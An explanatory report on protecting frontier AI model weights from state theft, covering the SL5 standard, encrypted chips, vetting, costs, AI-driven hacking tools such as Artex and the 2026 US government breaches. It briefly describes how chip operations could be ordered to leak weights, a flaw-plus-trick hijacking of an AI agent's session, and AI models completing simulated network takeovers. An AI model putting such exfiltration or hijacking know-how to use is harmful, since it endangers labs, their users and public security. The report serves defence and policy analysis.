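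Testing samples works poorly against an attacker who alters only a few chips. If 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000 contain a hidden circuit and the lab examines 100 at random, it has less than a 10 per cent chance of picking any of them. Even if it does, it might not recognise the circuit. The attack may still fail to reach the most valuable weights, because the ten altered chips may end up in machines that never hold them.

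#### The researchers

Under the current draft, all terminals on the isolated network are in Red Zones, where any researcher below the highest of the five vetting levels would need a constant escort. That might be tolerable for a dozen specialists but hardly for hundreds of people.

Vetting hundreds of people to that level would be difficult too. A company can search the records it may lawfully use, interview people who know the applicants, and ask applicants to fill in a form like the one for a US security clearance, but it cannot search an intelligence agency's files. The standard leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. It also notes that privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict staff monitoring.

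Using the government's own clearances would cause other problems. Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of the task force, said in her talk *Security* that US clearances take too long for AI companies, and that these companies employ many technical staff who are not US citizens. She thought it would be extremely hard to get leading engineers to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. Secured offices in cities would spare them the move but require long-distance connections, and according to the standard, it is unclear whether anyone can protect those from a capable state.

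Researchers who study or modify the weights would slow down the most. The standard bans interactive coding in the enclave, so they could not change a line, run the program and immediately try again. If approving each change took a day, a team that now tests five changes in a row in one day would need five days. Other experiments can run outside the enclave under looser rules, and under the standard, AI models are expected to do many of them.

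### Chips that keep the weights encrypted

Ideally, the weights would be readable only inside the AI chips that run the model. This takes several steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a unique secret key into each chip.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its built-in software carries a valid signature.
3. The chip sends the lab a signed statement of its identity and the software it is running, a procedure called *attestation*.
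4. If the statement is correct, the lab sends the chip the key to the weights in a form that only this chip can read.
5. The chip decrypts the weights in memory that the host cannot read, and encrypts everything it sends to other chips.

A thief who copies a disk, taps a cable or takes over the host then gets only encrypted data. Microsoft is working on such systems with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, according to *AI Security Priorities*. Most of this work protects models that answer customers' questions. Protection for training is less advanced, even though training systems also hold valuable research and unfinished models.

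Current chips fall short of SL5. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a protected area of the host's main processor controls memory isolation and code verification, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights. The SL5 standard calls for the AI chip to control both functions itself. Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist, although a state may well be able to get a technician into the building.

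A chip that runs only approved operations may still leak a model's weights. One operation might copy numbers to a different part of memory, and another might send the contents of that part to the host. The model needs both, but an attacker who controls their order could use them to send out the weights. To prevent this, the chip could accept operations only in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Another option is to merge many small operations into larger ones that the lab has checked as a whole. The standard's developers don't yet know whether either method is practical for everything a lab does with its models.

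*AI Security Priorities* proposes a more radical design, a *secure weight module*: a sealed device that would store the weights, do all the computing itself, and offer no function except answering questions. It would have no operating system to attack, and it could erase its secrets if someone tried to open it. Companies already keep encryption keys in similar sealed devices, but those only do simple calculations, and a weight module would need the power of a full AI chip.

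No such module exists, and even a perfect one would not stop distillation. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against the most capable states will take 18 months to four years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years away. Three of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs and could profit from some of the recommendations. The paper discloses this, and independent reviewers examined the paper for bias.

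A lab would also struggle to find out whether its defences worked. Companies hire *red teams*, friendly hackers who attack a system to find its weaknesses. According to *AI Security Priorities*, commercial red teams can imitate criminals and some state operations, but none can fully imitate a state's best operations. The few teams that could do so are probably in intelligence agencies.

### Estimates of cost and time

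The cost estimates are rough and measure different things. The most careful one, a financial model of data centres by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), covers delay in general. In the model, how soon a site gets power affects its returns more than energy prices or taxes do.

| What | Estimate | Who made it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Building full-scale SL5 data centres | Tens of billions of dollars | Nevo, without a published calculation |
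| A national programme to make SL5 possible | Two to three years | Nevo, as part of a proposal to the US government |
| Readiness to switch to SL5 | By 2028 or 2029 | *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, as a target rather than a forecast |
| Hardware that resists tampering by top states | 18 months to four years | *AI Security Priorities*, citing leading firms |
| A one-year delay to a 100-megawatt US data centre | More than $500 million over its lifetime | Carnegie Endowment, from its financial model |

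Nevo's figure covers whole data centres, which would be expensive without any shielding or guards, and he does not say how much of the money labs would spend anyway, so the figure is not the extra cost of security. The Carnegie estimate does not cover security, but it gives an idea of what slow construction costs. If stricter building rules delayed a 100-megawatt site by three months, and losses grew evenly over the year, the delay would cost about $125 million.

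Estimates of how much strict security would slow research are only qualitative. Thiergart said that dividing a lab into compartments as strictly as secret US government programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs". She based this on her contacts with the companies, not on measurements. A lab could measure the slowdown by having one team work under SL5 rules for a few months and comparing its output with that of similar teams.

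A simpler data centre that only runs finished models could be ready sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that a highly secure site of this kind is possible today with proven technology. It would have fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. That could suit a government agency that wants to question a model about secret material, but not researchers who change the model and its software every day.

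Nevo also suggests starting with small sites that run models but don't train them. These would test the technology and could protect a model found to be dangerous after training. The task force has since begun building mock SL5 data centres with frontier labs, according to a staff profile by MATS, a research training programme. Mock-ups can expose practical problems but don't prove that the finished site would withstand a real attack.

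Official rules are at an earlier stage. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which examines threats to AI data centres and gaps in their protection. The draft's recommendations are basic, according to a law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation found that existing security standards don't define model weights, a lab's most valuable file, as critical data, so a data centre could comply without protecting the weights.

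### How AI changes attack and defence

AI models can now carry out long attacks on simulated networks without human help. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. In March 2026 it reported that GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 with the same computing budget. In April it reported that Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

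The simulated network had no security team defending it and was far easier to attack than an SL5 site would be, so the results are better evidence of the danger to ordinary, poorly defended companies. They also probably underestimate what the strongest models now in use can do, since labs have released newer ones since April.

AI may affect a lab's security mainly by making weaker attackers stronger. The most capable states already have their own experts, but AI can help them look for flaws in many products at once. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart mentioned that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers.

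Defenders can use the same abilities. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The finalists' systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. Another DARPA programme, TRACTOR, aims to translate old software automatically into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. Memory errors cause a large share of serious security flaws, so translating the software could remove many zero-days before anyone finds them.

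Attackers can often act sooner, though. Nevo points out that an attacker can use a newly found flaw at once, while a defender has to check that a repair does not break anything, get approval and install it on every machine. Updating an isolated data centre takes longer still, because staff must inspect and sign each update before it is installed. AI also produces new flaws. *AI Security Priorities* reports that about half of the new code at Google was AI-generated by early 2026, and that current models often write insecure code.

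Over the next few years, AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in large, old systems, such as a telephone network or a lab's office computers. Defenders have a better chance with a weight enclave, since it should contain little software and AI could help check all of it. Nevo wants DARPA to fund mathematical proofs that such software behaves as intended. A proof rules out whole classes of mistakes, though it doesn't protect against a bribed employee or a faulty chip.

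### Can a lab keep out a top-priority operation?

#### The case that it can

The task force and Nevo believe that years of work could make SL5 possible. Their best evidence is that most of the necessary components already exist. Governments have built shielded rooms for decades, companies keep encryption keys in sealed devices, and engineers know how to limit the speed of a connection. RAND's conclusion about secure data centres for finished models also supports this view.

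But nobody has combined these measures in a working lab, and the chips SL5 needs are not on the market. SL5 is also supposed to defeat only most top-priority operations, and some supporters would be satisfied if such an effort had an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing over two years. At 80 per cent, five independent two-year efforts would have about a two in three chance of at least one success.

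Time is also a problem. In May 2025 Thiergart said the work should be finished within one to two years and was already about three years late. The target is now 2028 or 2029, but Anthropic thinks models able to automate much of its research could plausibly arrive in early 2027.

#### The case that it cannot

Some security practitioners doubt that any measures could protect a file in regular use for two years against a state's top-priority operation. People, updates and spare parts have to enter the facility, and the weights must be readable somewhere for the model to run. States also have methods that are not on any public list. Stuxnet and the gaps in current chips support these doubts.

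However, people can use a model all day without opening the file that holds its weights. In the SL5 design, staff and programs send questions to the enclave and get text back, and the limit on how much data can leave works even if nobody notices the intruder. The sceptics' argument is stronger for the exceptions, such as backups or drives that carry weights between sites. A single drive can hold a whole model, so protecting it depends on encrypting the drive and keeping the key elsewhere. The argument is stronger still for algorithmic insights, which are small enough to pass through any limit.

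The sceptics also warn that organisations tend to replace a strict rule with a weaker one and call the two equivalent. SL5 could be weakened this way, because the current draft lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings. The draft itself questions whether such a certificate would mean much.

Neither side can settle the question by argument. The most useful evidence would come from having government hackers repeatedly try to steal from a working site. Nevo proposes such exercises every three months, led by the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command, using real zero-days, physical break-ins and actual employees' passwords. Repeated failure by the hackers would be strong evidence against the sceptics, though a foreign service might still know techniques that the Americans did not.

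#### The case that no lab will pay alone

Nevo argues that competition discourages labs from buying this much protection. A lab that slows its research for security may lose customers to rivals that do not. It would also bear only part of the damage from an attack. For example, if a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model for use in a war, the lab's profits would not suffer in peacetime.

None of the five leading developers promises to keep out top-priority state operations, though they do pay for security that customers want. Banks and government agencies like confidential computing because it also protects their own data, so labs can recover some of its cost. Few customers would pay extra for windowless offices or security measures that slow research.

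The labs' help with the SL5 standard suggests that they want the option of stronger protection, though helping costs them little compared with building the sites. Thiergart suggested offering labs cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules if they reach a certain security level. Nevo would have the US government own the most secure data centres and let private partners help run them, as it does with its national laboratories.

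Of these three views, the one about cost has the best support at present. That could change quickly, because governments might decide to pay after a confirmed theft or the arrival of a very dangerous model. Even with that money, tamper-resistant chips would take time to produce, so the task force wants to start now on whatever takes longest.

### What partial protection buys

A lab that can't reach SL5 can still slow a theft down. If the lab replaces its best model every six months and a theft takes three years, the thief gets a model several generations old. That model would be of little use in a technological race, but someone could still misuse it for hacking or weapons work.

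More layers of defence also give the lab more chances to notice an intruder. If an operation needs six steps and each has a 15 per cent chance of being detected, the attacker gets through unnoticed about 38 per cent of the time. If the chance of detection rises to 30 per cent per step, the attacker's success rate falls to about 12 per cent. The lab benefits only if someone investigates the alarms and can shut off access quickly.

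To get past SL4 protection, a state would usually have to use one of its few top-priority operations and risk exposing zero-days it had saved for other targets. It might decide that a model was not worth this, but it would probably go ahead if the model could speed up all of its research, including weapons research.

Labs can also prepare for a theft that succeeds. They can keep watermarked copies to help trace a leak, and decide in advance whom to warn. Before training a model unusually good at hacking, a lab can arrange for software makers to use it to find and repair flaws in their products. A thief who later ran the stolen model without safeguards would find fewer flaws to exploit.

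## Governments as protectors of the labs, and their own breaches

A lab that wants to withstand foreign intelligence services will need help from its own government, which has spies, police and secret files. But to help a lab, a government usually has to learn a good deal about it, and US agencies have repeatedly failed to protect information they held about people and companies. In November 2026, reports emerged of break-ins at the CIA, the FBI and several other parts of the US government, and unnamed officials suspect China.

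### What a government can offer

Neither the United States nor Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, publishes a full account of what it does to protect AI labs. The table shows what is publicly known.

| Kind of help | Why a lab can't do it alone | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat warnings | An intelligence service can read a foreign service's messages or have a source inside it | Public advisories, such as the one on distillation | Public advice and a free warning service for any British organisation |
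| Background checks | Companies cannot search intelligence files | Clearances, mainly for staff on classified contracts | Vetting, mainly for staff on government work |
| Counterintelligence | A company may not tap phones or follow foreign diplomats | FBI investigations, often after a lab calls | Advice on spies and insiders from a part of MI5, the domestic intelligence service |
| Security testing | No private team can fully imitate a top state operation | Tests of models and products | Tests of models and products |
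| Prosecution | Only the state can arrest and charge people | The Ding and Alfozan cases | A 2023 law against stealing trade secrets for a foreign power, with up to 14 years in prison |

Threat warnings may be the most useful of these. An engineer who gets a friendly message from a recruiter sees only the recruiter's profile, while the FBI may know that a Chinese intelligence officer runs the account. The FBI can share that only with someone cleared to hear it, or in a form that doesn't reveal how it knows. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House for classified channels between the labs and the intelligence agencies, and for faster clearances. The labs may already get some secret briefings, but Gupta reports that Brianna Rosen, the former White House official who examined the labs' security, was still calling for access to classified threat assessments and specialised expertise in December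 2026.

Governments have mostly tested the models, not the defences around the weights. In 2025, for example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that misled the model could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Neither government has announced a test in which its own hackers tried to steal a lab's weights, which is what Nevo proposes for SL5 sites.

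Prosecution comes only after a theft, and only if the police can reach the thief. The threat of it can deter an engineer in California but does little to deter a hacker in Beijing.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which directs agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). It also orders a plan within 90 days for giving the agencies enough computing power, including facilities with high security requirements (MeriTalk, *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies*). Those facilities would serve the agencies and depend on funding from Congress, so they would not necessarily protect a lab's own research.

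### What governments learn about the labs

Government testers often see a model before the public does. MeriTalk reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 asks, but does not require, companies to submit advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Testers usually query a model through an interface, so someone who hacked them might get enough access to distill the model but would not get its weights. The testers' notes are also sensitive because they record which tricks defeat a model's safeguards.

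Some government networks hold model weights. In 2024 Microsoft announced that it had installed GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. The agencies also know about some of the labs' discoveries, such as the encryption weaknesses that prompted the NSA's warning of December 2026.

A criminal case can give the government more of a lab's confidential material. Investigators presumably have copies of the recordings Alfozan allegedly made of OpenAI meetings. A court can seal such evidence, but in August 2025 the federal judiciary acknowledged sophisticated and persistent attacks on its case management system, which also contains sealed documents.

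The chemical industry offers a precedent for sharing security plans with the government. From 2007, US plants with dangerous chemicals had to submit their site security plans and the names of staff for checks against a terrorist watchlist. Congress let the programme lapse in July 2023, but CISA kept the data, and in January 2024 hackers broke into the system that stored it. CISA found no evidence that they had copied anything and said that the data was encrypted, but it warned the plants that someone might have seen their plans. An AI lab that hands over its security design should expect the government to keep it for years.

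### The personnel records of 2015

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which then ran background checks for most of the government, discovered that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, personnel files on 4.2 million, and 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. Many people were in more than one group. US officials blamed China, which denied that its government was involved.

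The background checks were the worst loss. Applicants for a clearance fill in a form of more than 100 pages about their relatives and friends abroad, debts, drug use and some kinds of mental health treatment. A foreign intelligence service can use the answers to decide whom to approach and what to offer or threaten. It can also use gaps in the records to look for spies, because the CIA kept its own files and an American diplomat without an OPM record might be one of its officers. The *Washington Post* reported that the CIA withdrew officers from Beijing as a precaution.

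The US Office of Personnel Management learned of one intruder in March 2014 and watched it for two months before shutting it out. By then a second intruder had entered with a contractor's stolen credentials, and it stayed until April 2015. House investigators concluded in 2016 that basic measures, such as two-factor authentication, could have prevented or greatly delayed the data theft.

OPM's network was unclassified, even though its files were extremely useful to a foreign intelligence service. If a lab sent 2,000 researchers for government vetting, the government would have a similar file on each of them. The Defense Department, which took over most background checks in 2019, has also had a breach of personnel data. Between October 2025 and July 2026, intruders accessed unencrypted files at its personnel data centre, according to Help Net Security's *Pentagon breach exposes personal data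 of more than 3 million people* (2026). The breach affected 2.76 million living people, and some records listed military jobs next to names and Social Security numbers.

The Pentagon hasn't said who the intruders were or whether they copied the files. There is no public evidence that a foreign government was behind the intrusion, according to Financial Express' *Pentagon security breaches* (2026). In September, the criminal group ShinyHunters also took sensitive data about FBI employees from the bureau's jobs website, according to CNN's *The FBI was hacked again* (2026).

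### How Artex works

In the summer of 2026 a Chinese engineer released Artex, a free program meant to help organisations test their own defences, according to India TV's *CIA, FBI systems allegedly breached by China-linked hackers using AI tool*. Attackers soon adapted it. The operator describes a goal in ordinary words, and AI agents turn it into commands. With little further human help, the agents can look for a way in, exploit flaws, gain greater privileges and send out data.

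An FBI alert of 13 November described incidents in which attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) adds that Artex looks for an organisation's less protected parts, such as old services and supplier portals, and can enter through a weaker partner. After a break-in that affected customers of one backup service, attackers tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 organisations.

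CISA and other agencies call such programs *agentic offensive frameworks*. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) explains that they use the same techniques and target the same flaws as human hackers, but work faster and against more organisations at once. CISA therefore recommends familiar defences: installing updates promptly, connecting fewer systems to the internet, and using phishing-resistant sign-in. A lab that already does this well has less to fear from Artex, though one forgotten server or careless supplier is now more likely to attract an attack.

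In an alert dated 30 November, CISA disclosed "numerous incidents" involving such programs at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. It did not name the victims or blame any country. A spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies the attackers had hit (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

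### The breaches of late 2026

Much of what the public knows about the individual break-ins comes from people who would not give their names.

| System | On the record | From unnamed officials and other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified system of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) | The CIA declined to comment | Some unclassified information exposed; China-linked hackers, with Artex believed to be the tool |
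| The FBI's National Crime Information Center | Trump acknowledged a breach; the FBI's director gave no details | China-linked hackers, probably with Artex |
| The Agriculture Department's system for paying farmers | The department told staff that hackers had got in | China-linked hackers, reportedly with Artex |
| The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network | "Unauthorized access to a limited subset of its systems" | No culprit named |
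| The Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command | No statement reported | A minor intrusion with Artex |

Hackaday (2026) describes the last two incidents and the Agriculture Department's message to staff. It also cites a *New York Times* report that the same breach affected the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images.

The CIA and ODNI use their breached system to analyse news, satellite images and commercial data. Starks (2026) reported in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* that, according to someone familiar with the breach, it did not involve classified networks. Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026) cites similar assurances from an unnamed official at each agency. Their account is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it.

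The material on such a system is mostly public, but Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that analysts' non-public searches can reveal US intelligence priorities and blind spots. If analysts had been researching particular Chinese AI companies or chip factories, their searches would show which ones.

Hackers breached an FBI database that police across the country use to share information about warrants and background checks. A foreign service that could read the database might learn that police were looking for one of its recruits. Starks (2026) reported in *Patel mum on FBI crime info database hack, citing ongoing investigation* that Kash Patel, the FBI's director, declined to discuss the breach because the investigation was continuing. Nobody has publicly said which records the hackers saw.

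On 4 December the *New York Times* reported that officials were "quite confident" that China-affiliated hackers had entered the CIA's system. Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) reported that officials and outside experts called Chinese involvement in the FBI breach only likely. The *New York Post* treated the use of Artex in the CIA, FBI and Agriculture breaches as a major sign that China was responsible.

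Artex alone is poor evidence of that, because anyone can download it. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels open to the internet. According to India TV, Microsoft reported on 25 November that both criminals and state hackers, including Salt Typhoon, had used the program. The officials may have better evidence that they have not published. Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* notes that it is also unclear how much damage the hackers did, or whether they went beyond the opportunistic probing that Chinese groups have long done.

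In November, a system that the NSA uses for classified communications went offline for a time. Starks lists the NSA among the agencies that suffered intrusions, but the Associated Press described an outage in a report that KSL carried as *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says*. Public reports therefore don't establish that hackers entered a classified network that autumn.

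### The administration's reply

The administration denied that the month's outages, which also hit banks and air traffic control, were part of a coordinated cyberattack. KSL reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on the Sunday news programmes that most of the outages came from the rush to repair software before hackers with AI could exploit it. Hurried repairs often break things, so this may well explain the outages, but it doesn't explain the break-ins.

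Trump said of the FBI breach that "it's not good" but that "maybe we'll learn things that we would have never learned otherwise", as quoted by Inquisitr. Asked about China's role, he said, "We spy on China, they spy on us." Hindustan Times also quotes his view that America spies better. Both countries do spy on each other, but a lab deciding whether to trust an agency with its secrets needs to know what the agency has repaired, and he didn't say.

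### Bodies the government has closed

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated the theft of officials' email in 2023, no longer exists. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, citing misuse of resources. The Board was investigating the Salt Typhoon hacks at the time and never published its findings. It would have been an obvious choice to investigate the breaches of late 2026.

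The government has also disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Justice and Commerce departments set up in 2023 to stop foreign states from illegally acquiring advanced American technology. It brought together prosecutors, FBI agents and export-control investigators, and Ding's first indictment was one of its cases. Prosecutors can still bring such cases, but they no longer have a standing team that knows the technology and the export rules.

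CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and those who remain now have more to do. Private companies that respond to cyberattacks told Reuters they were seeing 30 to 100 per cent more breaches than a year earlier, according to Greig. A lab attacked during such a surge may have to wait for help, so it would be wise to arrange that help in advance.

### From voluntary standards to a state project

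The mildest proposal is to publish standards and let the labs decide whether to follow them. NIST's draft on data centre security takes this approach, as does the request for early testing. Voluntary standards are quick to change and don't require a new regulator, but a lab can skip any that slow its research.

Gupta quotes Anne Neuberger, the former White House cybersecurity official, as saying the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A requirement would make it easier for a lab to spend money on security, because its competitors would have to do the same. The EU's AI Act already requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models sold there, and a California law makes large developers publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models. Neither law requires a lab to withstand an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

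A law requiring labs to meet a security standard would need inspectors with unusual skills and a fixed definition of success. If it required SL5 immediately, no lab could comply. A more realistic law might require full SL3 now and SL4 by a set date, with government hackers testing the labs' security. The inspectors' reports would list each lab's weaknesses, so the regulator would have to protect those reports as carefully as the lab protects its weights.

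Rosen puts more emphasis on what the government should provide, including expertise and threat assessments. She says the labs would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and limit employees' access, all of which could slow their work. The government's expertise and assessments would help a lab decide which measures to introduce first.

Representative Ro Khanna wrote letters about the issue in September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar questioned Anthropic about its models' break-ins. Individual members of Congress can draw attention to a problem this way, but the recipients don't have to answer.

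Leopold Aschenbrenner went furthest in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024 after OpenAI fired him. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running the most advanced AI development, probably through contracts or a joint venture with the labs and cloud companies. He also expected a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure site. He argued that only a government could enforce the vetting, isolation and secrecy the work would need, and that an elected government with checks on its power would be a safer owner than a company's chief executive.

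His security argument draws on the government's long experience of guarding nuclear secrets, but the government's record is mixed. The wartime project to build the atomic bomb had remote sites, guards, censorship and limits on what each worker was told. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at its Los Alamos laboratory, still gave the design to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb in 1949 was close to a copy. Nevo's proposal for government-owned data centres run with private partners would leave more of the research in companies but face the same danger from insiders.

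### What the lab's own state would gain

A government that guards a model can usually also use it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows why a lab might object to this. The company refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to MeriTalk, Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a "supply chain risk", a label normally reserved for foreign threats. Anthropic sued. The company could refuse the government because it controlled its own models. Refusing would be harder if they were in a government building.

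NSPM-11 gives the government more power over AI companies. It directs agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or substantially change an AI system the agencies rely on. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026) explains that this affects companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. An army has good reason not to depend on a supplier that can switch off its software during a war, but the same policy removes a check on government misuse.

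The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance, though the government has much influence over what counts as lawful. It also revoked some Biden administration restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.

Secrecy would make misuse harder to discover. An Anthropic employee who thinks a model is dangerous can resign and say so publicly, within the limits of a contract, but someone who did the same on a classified project could go to prison. Outside researchers would also lose access. If every leading lab joined one project, a small number of officials would control the most capable models, and few people could challenge them.

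Some kinds of protection carry much less of this risk. Soldiers can guard a data centre's fence without being able to read the weights, provided the lab keeps the decryption keys and its chips run only approved software. The state could still get a court order or seize the building, but the lab would notice.

### Whether breached agencies can still protect a lab

A government that can't protect the CIA's systems can still give Anthropic most kinds of security help. A break-in at the Agriculture Department doesn't show how well NSA hackers can test a lab. Prosecutors don't need a lab's full security design, and a warning about a foreign recruiter is just as useful if the agency sending it was recently breached.

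The argument is stronger where the agency has to keep the lab's information. If a lab gives its security plans to six agencies, each with a five per cent chance of losing them in a given year, there is more than a one in four chance that at least one of them will. The risk depends heavily on which network the plans are on. Ordinary office networks have to exchange email with the outside world, and the CIA's breached system needed an internet connection to work. Classified networks don't need outside connections, and most of the known losses from them had a different cause.

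| Year | What happened | How |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Malicious software spread on the US military's classified networks | An infected USB drive |
| 2010 | WikiLeaks published hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents | Chelsea Manning, an army analyst, copied them to discs |
| 2013 | Newspapers published NSA surveillance documents | Edward Snowden, a contractor, took them |
| 2016 | The FBI found about 50 terabytes of data, some of it secret, at Harold Martin's home | Martin, an NSA contractor, had taken material home for some 20 years |
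| 2017 | WikiLeaks published the CIA's hacking tools | Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, copied them |
| 2023 | Secret military assessments appeared on the chat service Discord | Jack Teixeira, an air guardsman, posted them |

Five of the six cases involved someone with authorised access. The list probably overrepresents insiders who publish what they take, because a foreign service that got into a classified network would keep quiet about it, and the breached agency might not know. A CIA review after the 2017 leak concluded that the agency might still have been unaware of the loss if Schulte's material had gone to a foreign state and had not been published.

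The same review estimated that between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes were taken. The CIA could not be more precise because it did not monitor users' activity on the network where its hackers built their tools. Staff shared administrator passwords, and the network had no effective controls on removable drives. At the upper estimate, Schulte took as much data as 17 copies of a two-terabyte model.

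Losing a secret hacking method can do damage far beyond the agency that held it. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. North Korea used one of them in WannaCry, a malicious program that disrupted British hospitals in May 2017. If an agency that now holds the labs' methods for breaking encryption lost them, the damage could be at least as great.

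A classified site would probably protect weights against remote hackers better than a lab's current network does. To protect them against insiders, it would need the same measures that the SL5 standard sets for a private lab, such as requiring two people for critical operations and physically limiting outgoing data, because classification doesn't provide these by itself.

A lab can accept government help while limiting the sensitive information that could be stolen from the government. It can have government hackers test its security on its own premises and keep their report there. It can show officials its security design without giving them a copy, and ask for only a yes or no on a job applicant. Background checks are the hardest to handle this way, because investigators have to write down what they learn, and a researcher can't change the family details and personal history in a stolen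 file.
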